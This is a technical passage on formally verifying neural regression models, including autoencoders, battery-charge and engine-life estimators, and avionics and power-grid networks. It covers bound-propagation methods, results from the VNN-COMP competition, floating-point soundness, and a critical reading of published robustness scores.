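A star set has the same centre and directions, but it allows any linear constraints on the weights:

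$$x = c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad C\alpha \le d$$

Here $C$ is a matrix, $d$ is a list of limits and each row is one constraint. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The centre is the origin, the directions are the two axes, both weights lie between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 1. No zonotope has this shape, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

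A star set can therefore include the ReLU triangle directly, with one new weight and three new constraints per unit. It can also describe faults more precisely than a box can. If $\alpha_t$ is the error at time $t$, the constraints $\alpha_{t+1} - \alpha_t \le r$ and $\alpha_t - \alpha_{t+1} \le r$ limit how fast the error can change. This excludes jagged signals that a slow drift would not produce.

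These constraints make the limits harder to calculate. To find a number's highest or lowest value in a star set, the verifier solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. A layer with 200 uncertain units may need 400 linear programs, two per unit. For an exact result, the verifier cuts the star in two at each corner of the activation function and adds one constraint to each half.

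*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how NNV, the star-based tool that Pal and Johnson used on their autoencoder, combines these options. NNV first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, an input in the set that violates the requirement. If it finds none, it tries a loose over-approximation, then a tighter one, and finally the exact method where possible.

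### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, a widely used method, computes limits by working backwards from the output. It starts by writing the output as a weighted sum of ReLU units. For an upper limit, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight by a line above the unit's graph, and each unit that has a negative weight by a line below it. The result is a linear function of the previous layer. CROWN repeats this step until it has a linear function of the network's input, then substitutes the limits of the input set into that function.

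The lines depend on limits for every hidden unit, so the verifier computes those limits one layer at a time. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line can be any line $\lambda z$ with $0 \le \lambda \le 1$, since all of these lie on or below the graph. In the example, a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives $y \ge d$, so the lower limit is −0.2. Equal slopes cancel $d$ and give the true lower limit of 0. α-CROWN, an extension of the method, therefore uses gradient ascent to adjust the slopes step by step in the direction that tightens the limit. For given limits on the hidden units, the best slopes give the same result as a linear program with the triangles, so there is no need to solve the program.

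### Branch-and-bound

The triangle isn't always exact. Take the same input $d$ and another small network:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2d)$$

The two terms are always equal, so $y$ is always zero. But under the triangle relaxation each unit's output can vary within a range. At $d = 0$, one term can be 0.1 while the other is 0, so the computed bounds on $y$ are −0.1 and 0.1. No relaxation that treats the two units separately can prove that $y$ stays within 0.05 of zero.

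Branch-and-bound solves such cases by splitting the problem only where necessary. It first computes limits for the whole set. If these don't prove the requirement, it divides the problem in two and computes limits for each part. It sets aside the parts that pass and keeps dividing the others until every part passes, a counterexample appears or time runs out. Here one split at $d = 0$ is enough, because both terms equal $d$ when $d$ is positive and zero when it is negative, so their difference is zero in both parts.

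| Method | Limits for ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) | Limits for ReLU(d) − ½ReLU(2d) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.2 | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotope | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | One more direction per uncertain unit |
| Star set with triangles | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Linear programs for each unit |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Backward passes and slope adjustment |
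| Splitting | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | Up to 2 cases for each uncertain unit, multiplied together |

A verifier can split either the units or the input range. Splitting the input works well when few input values vary, but if 150 vary, halving each range once would produce $2^{150}$ boxes. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool PyRAT can split the inputs on small problems and splits the ReLU units on larger networks.

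Exact verification is realistic for a single spike at a known position, even where it is impractical for noise on every sample. Only $d$ varies, so the inputs lie on a line, and each unit in the first layer changes sign at most once along it. Twenty units therefore divide the line into at most 21 pieces. A second layer of 20 units divides each piece into at most 21 smaller ones, giving at most 441 in total, compared with a worst case of $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) combinations of signs.

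Much recent work tries to reduce the number of cases. Zhou and colleagues' method, built into the tool α,β-CROWN, removes parts of the input region that cannot contain a violation and tightens the bounds on hidden units in the rest. The α,β-CROWN team reports that the method cut both problem size and running time by more than 50 percent on networks that certify a controller's stability.

Splitting is complete for ReLU networks because each part eventually becomes linear. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves, so splitting never makes them exactly linear. For networks that use them, more splits bring the bounds closer to the true range, but a requirement that holds with almost no margin may remain undecided.

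### What an autoencoder changes

An autoencoder for a signal of 100 samples has 100 outputs, compared with one for a remaining-life estimator. Each output needs a lower and an upper limit, so there are 200 bounds. They can use the same hidden-layer calculations, but the best slopes and splits for one output may be poor for another. The requirement fails if a single bound fails. In the competition's file format, VNN-LIB, a specification describes a counterexample. For this autoencoder it would list 200 alternatives (sample 1 too high, sample 1 too low, and so on), and the verifier must show that all of them are impossible.

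Using an autoencoder as an alarm requires a bound on its reconstruction error. Bounding the input and output separately gives a loose bound. If a perfect autoencoder receives a value between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies in the same range, and interval subtraction gives an error of up to 0.2 even though the true error is zero. To avoid this overestimate, the verifier has to keep both terms of the subtraction as functions of the same input.

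One competition benchmark, LinearizeNN, needed a similar comparison. Its proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output side of the network, because the file format could not express a condition involving both. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, version 1.0 of the format also could not express properties that involve several runs of the same network. Monotonicity over a whole operating domain is one such property, because it compares the outputs for two inputs that both vary. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one specification.

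A verifier can use the bottleneck by first bounding the code and then checking the decoder for all codes within those bounds. The T700 network's code has four numbers, so dividing each one's range into ten gives 10,000 small boxes, which is manageable. Dividing the ranges of 100 input samples the same way would give 10^100 boxes, far too many to check.

A competition benchmark with image generators supports this idea. The networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs, and three tools solved all 21 instances. An image generator resembles a decoder, but this result doesn't cover the encoder, which processes the long input.

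Bounding the code first loosens the output bounds, because a box around the code includes combinations that the encoder never produces, and the decoder spreads the resulting error over the whole signal. If the limit on one code number is 0.02 too wide and a linear decoder multiplies that number by 3 for some sample, the sample's limit becomes 0.06 too wide, which alone exceeds an ε of 0.05.

Longer input windows add variables to the star set. With noise on all 17 features over 30 time steps, the engine model's star set has 510 variable weights before the first layer, and each ReLU unit whose input can change sign adds another. In a convolutional encoder, a spike in one sample affects only nearby positions at first. With five-sample filters and a stride of one, it affects five positions after the first layer, nine after the second and 13 after the third. The verifier can treat the other positions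 as constants until a fully connected layer mixes them.

Some time-series networks apply the same fully connected layer at every time step. Pal and colleagues show that such a layer maps a star set to another star set exactly for signals of any length, so engineers do not have to fix the window length in advance.

Recurrent layers are harder to bound because they feed their result at one time step into the next. The common long short-term memory (LSTM) layer also uses sigmoid and tanh functions and multiplies variables together. Pal added an over-approximate analysis of LSTM layers to NNV. Looseness in the bounds can accumulate over time steps. If each step adds 0.01 of unnecessary width and carries over 90 percent of the unnecessary width from the previous step, the total is just under 0.1 after 30 steps. If each step still adds 0.01 but enlarges the previous unnecessary width by 10 percent,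 the total is about 1.6, too wide to be useful for a signal between 0 and 1.

### How the tools perform

The annual competition VNN-COMP offers the broadest comparison of verification tools. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. The tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost. They earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and received none for a timeout or "unknown". For each benchmark, the organisers scaled the points so that the best tool received 100.

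Three benchmarks consist of regression models, and their tasks differ widely. The remaining-life networks from Collins Aerospace (collins-rul-cnn) take 400 to 800 input values. The nn4sys networks do jobs inside computer systems, such as locating records in a database. The ml4acopf networks predict operating settings for a power grid. The table combines the overall ranking with the share of instances that each tool solved on these benchmarks, as Kaulen and colleagues report them:

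| Place | Tool | Main method | Total score | collins-rul-cnn | nn4sys | ml4acopf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch-and-bound | 1566.9 | 100% | 100% | 91.3% |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Logical case search with bounds | 1430.2 | 100% | 61.9% | – |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch-and-bound | 1228.4 | 100% | 20.6% | 56.5% |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 987.2 | 100% | – | – |
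| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 100% | 8.8% | 24.6% |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 100% | 11.3% | – |
| 7 | SobolBox | Sampling and local search | 593.3 | 54.8% | 55.2% | 82.6% |

A dash means the tool has no result on that benchmark. The total covers 16 benchmarks, most of them for classifiers, and excludes ml4acopf, which was in a separate track.

Six tools solved all 62 remaining-life instances, proving 39 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 23. This is encouraging, but the robustness properties vary only 2 to 16 of the input values, which makes them much easier to verify than properties that allow noise on every sensor at every time step.

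On nn4sys, all 194 properties were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored full marks. SobolBox's results there therefore need caution, because it samples inputs and searches nearby for the worst ones, and its developer describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound. For the same reason, a safety case cannot count as proofs its 54 positive results on ml4acopf, where it came second. PyRAT came next, solving a little over half of the instances. The power-grid networks in ml4acopf are difficult partly because they include sines, cosines and products.

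NNV and nnenum scored low on nn4sys because they ran out of time or could not handle the instances. Neither received a penalty there. A benchmark may take at most six hours, so the 194 instances get less than two minutes each on average. An engineer verifying one autoencoder before release can let a tool run for days. None of the 25 benchmarks is a signal-repairing autoencoder, so the ranking is only a rough guide to which tool would work best on one.

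α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when the field had grown to 13 tools. A new tool from Stony Brook University, Vibecheck, came second, followed by PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV.

### When a verifier is wrong

Verification software can contain errors, and two benchmarks in 2025 tested for them. One benchmark, SAT ReLU, used 100 networks built from logic puzzles with known answers. SobolBox found 10 valid counterexamples but gave 33 wrong answers, and scored −4,850 points. The other six tools gave no wrong answers, though three left many instances unsolved.

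The second benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples. Its designers include the faculty lead of the α,β-CROWN team. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances, while NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA wrongly reported 18.

Whether the competition counted these as errors depended on the numerical tolerance used in scoring. The organisers had found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another because the machines rounded differently, so they scored everything twice, with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, errors rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT. NNV's errors rose from 0 to 19, all on one image-classification benchmark.

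Some of these additional errors are not clearly mistakes, because a tolerance changes the problem slightly. One tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a violation of the relaxed one. The 2026 organisers therefore accepted no tolerance on the input. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earned points, but it did not count as proof that another tool was wrong. The organisers also ran every counterexample on a fixed software version, and acknowledge that borderline cases could still turn out differently elsewhere.

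An engineer can avoid most of these disputes by asking for a margin. If ε is 0.05, a proved limit of 0.049 is far more useful than one of 0.0499999. Running a second tool based on a different method also helps. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a positive result usually comes with nothing that can be checked as easily. Kaulen and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that other software can check. In the meantime, running the network on sample inputs can expose some errors. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, compares sampled outputs with its computed limits, and any output outside them reveals a fault in the verifier.

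### The deployed network is a different function

Even a perfect verifier usually proves properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network computes in floating point, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits, so its output can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision, with results rounded down. Computed from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ rounds down to $2^{53}$, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

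A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the ideal network, which uses exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain the output of the deployed network. Theoretical soundness provably does not imply practical soundness. Verifying at higher precision doesn't help, because the bounds are still calculated for the ideal network. Every verifier tested failed to correctly bound the outputs of networks built with hidden behaviour that appears only with a certain precision or order of operations.

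Their networks are classifiers built to deceive. For a regression model that a team has trained itself, a standard result from numerical analysis shows how large the effect can be. If a unit adds $n$ products $w_i x_i$, and each operation has a relative rounding error of at most $\rho$, then for any order of addition

$$|\text{computed sum} - \text{exact sum}| \le \frac{n\rho}{1 - n\rho} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i x_i|$$

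provided no number becomes too large or too small for the format. In single precision, $\rho$ is $2^{-24}$. With 100 products of size 1 or less, the error is at most about 0.0006, or roughly 1 percent of an ε of 0.05. With 16-bit numbers, $\rho$ is $2^{-11}$ and the same formula gives a limit of about 5, which proves nothing useful. Many 16-bit systems add in higher precision to reduce this problem, but the engineer has to confirm that the target hardware does so.

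The rounding error then becomes another item in the error budget and needs its own bound, carried through all the layers. Calculating this bound from the actual weights also offers some protection against a manipulated model, because a network whose deployed output can differ greatly from its ideal output must have a large rounding bound somewhere. Szász and colleagues warn, however, that practical soundness takes considerably more computation.

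Rounding can also break a property that holds exactly for the ideal network. For example, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the SoftSign activation function never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A proof that predicted remaining life never rises with wear may therefore fail in the last digits of the deployed output, so the requirement should allow a small tolerance. The paper also tests whether automated tools for checking ordinary software can verify neural network code directly, which earlier attempts had done with mixed results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in certificates based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change with its input.

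Fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every number as a whole number of small steps, avoids part of the problem because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order unless the total overflows. Szász and colleagues mention it as a promising route to practical soundness, because the rounding error of quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits, for example in 8 bits) has a known limit. Quantisation changes the network, so the engineer should verify the quantised version. If the weights range from −1 to 1 and 8 bits provide 255 steps, each weight can move by up to 0.004, and a unit with 100 inputs of size 1 could shift by 0.4.

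Converting a network between tools can also introduce differences. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, shows how to run α,β-CROWN from MATLAB on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The recommended settings are for the competition's version of these networks, which scales its data differently, so the example first rescales the weights and inputs. A mistake in the rescaling would produce a valid proof about the wrong network. Comparing the outputs of the deployed program and the verified file on the same recorded inputs should reveal such a mistake.

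### Uncertain weights

The weights can also change after deployment, for example when an analogue chip reproduces them imprecisely or a memory fault alters a stored bit. Zubair and colleagues extend star sets to cover such changes. They give each affected weight an interval, so that one calculation covers infinitely many networks. For a fixed input $x$, a change in the weights shifts the layer's output in proportion:

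$$(W + \alpha E)\,x + b = (Wx + b) + \alpha\,(Ex)$$

$E$ marks the weight that changes and $\alpha$ is the size of the change. The change has the same form as a fault in the input, so the result is a star set with one direction for each uncertain weight. This set is exact if only one layer is perturbed. If a second layer is also uncertain, the changes multiply each other, and the method has to over-approximate. The same would happen if the input varied together with the weights, which is usual for a model that repairs faulty signals.

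In tests on image classifiers, ModelStar verified up to 60 percent more samples than earlier methods. It supports fully connected and convolutional layers, both common in autoencoders, but the experiments did not include regression models.

Small intervals model errors from imprecise hardware and quantisation better than they model memory faults. In the 32-bit format, flipping the most significant exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. An interval wide enough to include that value would not give a useful output bound. The system has to detect such a fault by other means, such as error-correcting memory or a regular checksum of the stored weights.

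## What published verifications of regression models found

Researchers have applied these methods to a signal-repairing autoencoder, to models of batteries, aircraft engines, bearings and fuel tanks, and to power grids. Most results cover only faulty versions of a few recorded signals. Only some models with few inputs have an error limit that holds over a whole input space. Several of the scores mix the effect of a fault with the model's ordinary inaccuracy.

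### A signal-repairing autoencoder

Pal and Johnson developed their problem with researchers at the Technical University of Munich, who use an autoencoder in a control loop. A sensor records a signal of fixed length, the autoencoder reconstructs it, a detector checks whether the reconstruction is acceptable, and a controller acts on the result. The controller needs inputs within a certain range because values outside it could make the whole loop fail.

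Pal and Johnson trained the autoencoder on 2,057 signals and kept 363 for testing. Each signal has 100 samples on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's five layers have 100, 75, 50, 75 and 100 units, so the code is half as long as the signal. They describe adding spikes only to the test signals, one per signal at a random time. The T700 network, by contrast, had a second round of training in which most sets contained a false value. If a network is trained without spikes, only its bottleneck can remove one, and a code of 50 numbers may let part of the spike through.

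The verification used a star set to represent a signal and its possible spike, and NNV passed this set through the network's layers. The paper reports output bounds for one example signal. These bounds pass at every time step with a permissible deviation of ±0.0389, and at 95 of 100 time steps with ±0.0233.

This result is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence about how the autoencoder handles the other 362 test signals, because it covers only one signal with a spike at one known position. The text also doesn't give the spike's size, so an engineer can't tell which faults the result covers.

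In operation, the detector cannot check the reconstruction the way verification does. Verification uses permissible limits that follow the clean signal from sample to sample, while the detector has only the faulty signal and the reconstruction. It could check the reconstruction against a fixed range, but if that range is the full scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.5 would pass even where the clean signal is 0.7.

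### A grade with two possible meanings

Pal and Johnson propose two measures for summarising such results. Percentage robustness is the share of time steps at which the output bounds lie within the permissible limits. The un-robustness grade compares the worst deviation with the permissible one. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the verified bounds at step $i$ and $s_i$ is the clean signal, their definition amounts to

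$$U = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\max_i \max\bigl(u_i - s_i,\; s_i - l_i\bigr)$$

The model passes at every step if $U$ is 1 or less.

The published grade for the limit of ±0.0233 is 1.55. The largest deviation occurs at step 96, where the verified lower bound is 0.6695 and the lower permissible limit is given as 0.7057. The published calculation divides the difference between these two values by 0.0233. This uses the bound's distance from the limit, but the definition uses its distance from the clean signal. If 0.7057 is the limit, the clean signal is 0.0233 higher, at 0.7290, so the deviation is 0.0595 and the grade is 2.55.

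That correction contradicts their other result, however. A deviation of 0.0595 would also exceed ±0.0389, and they report that the same bounds pass there. All the figures agree if 0.7057 is the clean signal itself and the paper labels it incorrectly:

| Meaning of 0.7057 | Clean signal at step 96 | Worst deviation | Within ±0.0389 | Within ±0.0233 | Grade by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
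| Lower permissible limit | 0.7290 | 0.0595 | No | No | 2.55 |
| Clean signal | 0.7057 | 0.0362 | Yes | No | 1.55 |

A labelling mistake seems the more likely explanation, but only the original data could confirm it. If the maximum permissible deviation is 0.05, as in the pressure example, the autoencoder passes with a worst deviation of 0.0362 but fails with one of 0.0595.

### Percentages as safety measures

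Percentage robustness counts failing steps but ignores how large the failures are and whether they occur together. In the pressure loop with a gain of 0.6, each step keeps half of the old deviation and adds 0.6 times the model's error, and the state has to stay within 0.06 of its target. If the error is 0.06 in size at five of 100 steps and zero at the others, percentage robustness is 95 percent wherever those five steps fall. If they are far apart, the state moves about 0.036 away from its target each time and recovers. If they are consecutive and the errors have the same sign, the deviation reaches 0.036, then 0.054, then 0.063, which is over the limit.

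In their 2023 study, Pal and colleagues added a more lenient measure called percentage overlap robustness. It is the fraction of the computed output range that lies within the permissible limits, averaged over all time steps. In their worked example, five time steps have overlaps of 2/2, 3/4, 3/5, 4/6 and 4/4, which average about 80 percent. They name two of these steps as robust in the text, which would make the percentage robustness 40 percent, but they count three in their calculation and get 60 percent.

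A reachable set shows which outputs are possible but not how likely each one is, so an overlap of 80 percent does not mean an 80 percent chance of a safe output. The most common outputs could all lie in the part outside the limits. The method also over-approximates, so part of the computed range may contain values the network never outputs, and a looser method can give the same network a lower score.

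The average can also be high despite a severe excursion. Suppose the permissible error is ±0.05 and the computed error bounds are within that limit at 99 of 100 steps. At the remaining step, the computed error ranges from −0.05 to 0.95. A tenth of that range is within the limits, so the overlap score is 99.1 percent and percentage robustness is 99 percent, while the un-robustness grade is 19.

Pal and colleagues recommend the overlap measure for applications that allow some flexibility in performance, and percentage robustness for those that need a more conservative approach. If any excursion beyond the limit is hazardous, partial overlap is a failure. If small excursions are acceptable, it is safer to set a wider ε for the hazard and require every step to pass. The un-robustness grade suits this requirement better than either percentage. The worst deviation in the signal's own units is more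 useful than the grade because other engineers can compare it with their own limits.

A low score on either percentage measure doesn't prove that the model is unsafe, because the bounds are over-approximate. Only a counterexample would prove that.

### Battery charge

The 2023 study applied these measures to two convolutional networks. One estimates the state of charge of a lithium-ion cell from five features, including voltage, current and temperature. The training data came from one driving cycle at 25 degrees Celsius, and the test data from −10 degrees. Pal and colleagues checked 100 consecutive time steps on a laptop-class processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

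With noise on only one feature, the network passed at all 100 steps for every noise level up to 10 percent of the mean. With noise on all five features, the results changed abruptly:

| Noise on all features | Steps within limits | Overlap | Average run time, noise at last step | Average run time, noise at all 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 0.77 s | 36 s |
| 2.5% | 0% | 73.87% | 0.83 s | 59 s |
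| 5% | 0% | 35.95% | 0.90 s | 92 s |

The scores are the same whether the noise affects only the last step or all 30.

The pass at 1 percent shows more than robustness to noise, because the permissible limits are ±5 percent around the actual charge. The proof therefore covers the model's ordinary error as well as the effect of the noise. At those 100 steps, the estimate stays within these limits even at a temperature far from that of the training data.

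The overlap figures suggest that the computed range widens gradually as noise increases, even though the share of steps that pass falls from 100 percent to 0. If the computed range at 2.5 percent noise contains the whole permissible range, an overlap of 73.87 percent means that it is about 1.35 times as wide. At 5 percent noise it is about 2.78 times as wide, so doubling the noise roughly doubles the width. If the two ranges also have the same centre, the computed one reaches the limits at a noise level of about 1.8 percent. All 100 steps cross the limits at nearly the same noise level, which lies between the tested levels of 1 and 2.5 percent. Repeating the calculation between those levels would find the largest noise for which every step passes, a figure engineers could compare directly with a sensor's specification.

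Pal and colleagues suggest that noise at the last time step affects the output most. Their figures support the stronger conclusion that noise at the 29 earlier steps makes almost no difference. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why the overlap scores for the two noise patterns agree to two decimal places. The network may effectively be estimating the charge from its latest inputs. This isn't necessarily a fault, because two of the five features are average voltage and average current, which already summarise the past.

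Noise at all steps makes verification much slower. For a single feature, the average time rises from 0.71 to 21 seconds, which is about 30 times longer, although the text describes it as almost three times longer. At 92 seconds each, 100 checks take about two and a half hours, which is acceptable before a release but far too slow for checking each estimate during operation.

The researchers also replaced negative lower bounds with zero, since a negative charge has no meaning. The published bounds therefore apply to the network followed by a step that raises negative outputs to zero. The deployed software has to include that step, or the controller could receive a negative value, which the bounds exclude.

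### Remaining engine life

The other network predicts how many operating cycles an aircraft engine has left, using 17 features from a public set of simulated engines. Pal and colleagues picked one test engine at random and allowed a deviation of ±10 around its actual remaining life. With noise on one feature at one time step, the bounds stayed within that range at 13 of 100 steps. The result was the same when they increased the noise and when they applied it to all 17 features at that step.

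They note that the network follows the actual remaining life poorly. For single-step noise, percentage robustness and overlap are both 13 percent. The 13 passing steps account for the whole overlap score, so the overlap at the other 87 steps must be zero, apart from rounding. The computed range contains every possible output, including the one for the clean input, so the clean prediction at those 87 steps is also outside the limits. The network therefore misses the true remaining life by more than 10 at 87 of 100 steps, even without noise.

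This means that the 13 percent measures accuracy. To see the effect of noise, one has to look only at the 13 steps where the clean prediction is good enough. For noise on one feature at all 30 time steps, the published figures give:

| Noise, as in the results table | Steps within limits | Overlap | Accurate steps that still pass | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 13.31% | 13 of 13 | 33 s |
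| 2.5% | 12% | 13.13% | 12 of 13 | 62 s |
| 5% | 8% | 12.64% | 8 of 13 | 108 s |

Where the network is accurate, it tolerates small noise on this feature well, but the largest noise removes the guarantee at five of the 13 steps. The overlap score falls only from 13.31 to 12.64 percent, because the output ranges at those five steps still lie mostly within the limits. Anyone who checked only that score could miss the lost guarantees.

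The noise levels are uncertain. The text gives them as 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent of the mean, but the results table lists 1, 2.5 and 5 percent. The plot's caption matches the table, so the larger values are probably correct. If the text is right, the network loses those five steps at a fifth of the noise listed in the table.

More verification would achieve little for a model like this one until the team reduced its error on clean inputs. A simple test on recorded data could reveal such a large error in seconds, so it makes sense to run one before a long reachability calculation.

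### Bearing life in aircraft

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a similar task in the ForMuLA project, which ended with a report in April 2023. Their convolutional network estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists the demonstrations, in which the partners used statistical methods to check data quality and formal methods to check stability, robustness and monotonicity. They also assessed how well the methods scale to larger problems. Cofer uses "stability" for the response to small disturbances around training data, which Pal and colleagues call robustness. Cofer's "robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the operating domain. Readers comparing two safety documents therefore have to check the formulas, because the same word may refer to different guarantees.

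*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* describes a verification in two steps. The first used abstract interpretation, a family of methods that enclose all possible values in simpler sets, such as intervals or zonotopes. The second used simulation to search for counterexamples. The property holds if the enclosing set lies within the limits, and it is false if the simulation finds a violation. The remaining cases are undecided, and a project has to report them separately instead of counting them as passes.

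EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of EASA's objectives, but that the tools must scale better before they are suitable for larger models. Their summary gives no pass rates. The closest public figures are from Kirov and Rollini's benchmark for the same kind of estimator. The tools in the 2025 competition found counterexamples to 23 of 62 properties in that benchmark.

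Some of the counterexamples behind the 37 percent failure rate may describe conditions that never occur, because the benchmark's robustness properties shift several inputs by between 5 and 40 percent, and a healthy sensor would rarely be wrong by 40 percent. The results show that the tools can decide whether such properties hold for this kind of model. They don't establish whether the estimator for the aircraft's bearings is safe, because nobody derived the limits from a hazard.

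### Error limits over a whole input space

Except for the range properties in the bearing benchmark, these results cover only inputs close to recorded ones. For models with few inputs, a verifier can instead divide the whole input space into cells and prove an error limit in each. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents such a method from Collins Aerospace for networks that approximate a function over a bounded space with few dimensions.

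The verifier divides the input space into coarse cells and tries to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, it samples or generates more reference data and divides the cell into smaller ones, using heuristics to keep the amount of new data as small as possible. When every cell passes, the error is below the threshold for all inputs in the space, including those between the training points. Clavière demonstrates the method on a neural network that performs an avionics function.

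Such a proof needs information about the correct answer throughout each cell. A reference value at one point is not enough, because the truth may change within the cell. One way to close the gap is to limit how fast the true function $g$ can change. Suppose there is one input, the cell has width $w$ and centre $c$, and the slope of $g$ never exceeds $L$. If the verifier shows that the network's output in the cell lies between $l$ and $u$, then everywhere in the cell

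$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \max\bigl(u - g(c),\; g(c) - l\bigr) + \frac{Lw}{2}$$

With a slope of at most 2 and a cell width of 0.04, the last term is 0.04. If ε is 0.05, only 0.01 remains for the network's error. Halving the cell width reduces the last term to 0.02 and leaves 0.03. Smaller cells also tighten the output bounds, so a failed proof often succeeds after a few divisions if the network is accurate there.

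*Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) examines an inverse model for an aircraft fuel gauge. An inverse model works backwards from sensor readings to the quantity that caused them, in this case the mass of fuel in the tanks. The paper bounds the model's error at each fuel level by searching for the worst combination of the aircraft's roll and pitch. Verification took 1.52 hours, or 0.731 seconds per cell for about 7,500 cells.

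The verified limits were much higher than the largest errors that sampling found. Part of this gap may come from loose bounds, which would require a tighter proof, and part may be real errors that the samples missed, which would require a better network. Errors were also noticeably higher in one corner of the range of roll and pitch, which suggests that the network needs more training data there.

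The proof covers only sensor noise of up to three standard deviations, which accounts for 96.81 percent of the probability. A single normally distributed quantity stays within three standard deviations 99.73 percent of the time, but the probability that twelve independent ones all do is $0.9973^{12}$, or about 96.8 percent. The proof therefore does not cover roughly one case in 31.

The number of cells is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. If each input range has 50 divisions, two inputs give 2,500 cells, four give 6.25 million and 17, as in the engine model, give about $7.6 \times 10^{28}$. Using cells of uneven size reduces these numbers, but they still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Cofer therefore argues for starting with networks that have a few scalar inputs with known limits, such as those for fuel measurement. Conventional software can often do the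 same jobs, but the network saves memory or computing time.

When the inputs can take only a fixed set of values, an engineer may be able to test every combination instead of constructing a proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes running the network on each combination and comparing the output with a table of correct answers. A small lookup table then handles the inputs for which the two differ. Four inputs of 256 values each have about 4.3 billion combinations, which take 72 minutes to test at a million per second. A fifth such input increases the time to nearly 13 days.

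If the test runs the deployed program on the target hardware, it also includes the effects of rounding in the computation, which most formal proofs leave out. The test does not cover values between the grid points, so the system has to round every input to the grid before the network receives it. The error budget should include the error from rounding the inputs.

### Correlated inputs

Liu notes in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that engineers commonly describe the operating domain by the observed range of each input, as if the inputs were independent. Aircraft sensors often measure related quantities, so the resulting box can include combinations of values that never occur. Dividing the box into cells wastes effort on those combinations, and a counterexample found among them is not useful for certification.

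For example, suppose two pressures both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.05. The possible pairs fill a band with an area of $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 0.10. The pairs in the other 90 percent of the box are physically impossible, but a proof for the whole box has to cover them.

Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the recorded points $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Every input in it is a weighted average of those points:

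$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i p_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i = 1$$

These are linear constraints on the weights, so a star set can represent the hull directly, and Liu reports that leading verification tools support it. The hull is still an approximation. If the possible conditions lie on a curve, the hull includes impossible points on the inner side of the curve. It also leaves out any real condition beyond the recorded data, so the proof no longer covers an unrecorded cold start.

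A fault breaks the correlation between the readings, so faulty inputs often lie outside the hull. A proof that covered only the hull would exclude the faults that the autoencoder is supposed to repair. The engineer can use the hull for the clean signal and add the fault as a separate direction, $x = \sum_i \lambda_i p_i + \alpha v$. The input set then includes the spikes but still excludes impossible clean signals.

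### Power-grid dispatch

Grid operators regularly solve an optimisation problem, optimal power flow, to decide how much each generator should produce. A neural network can predict the solution much faster, but it may ask a generator for more than it can deliver or overload a line. The useful guarantee is the worst violation over all the demands that can occur. If $p_g(d)$ is the predicted output of generator $g$ for demand $d$, the worst violation of the generators' upper limits is

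$$V = \max_{d \in D}\; \max_g\, \bigl(p_g(d) - p_g^{\max}\bigr)$$

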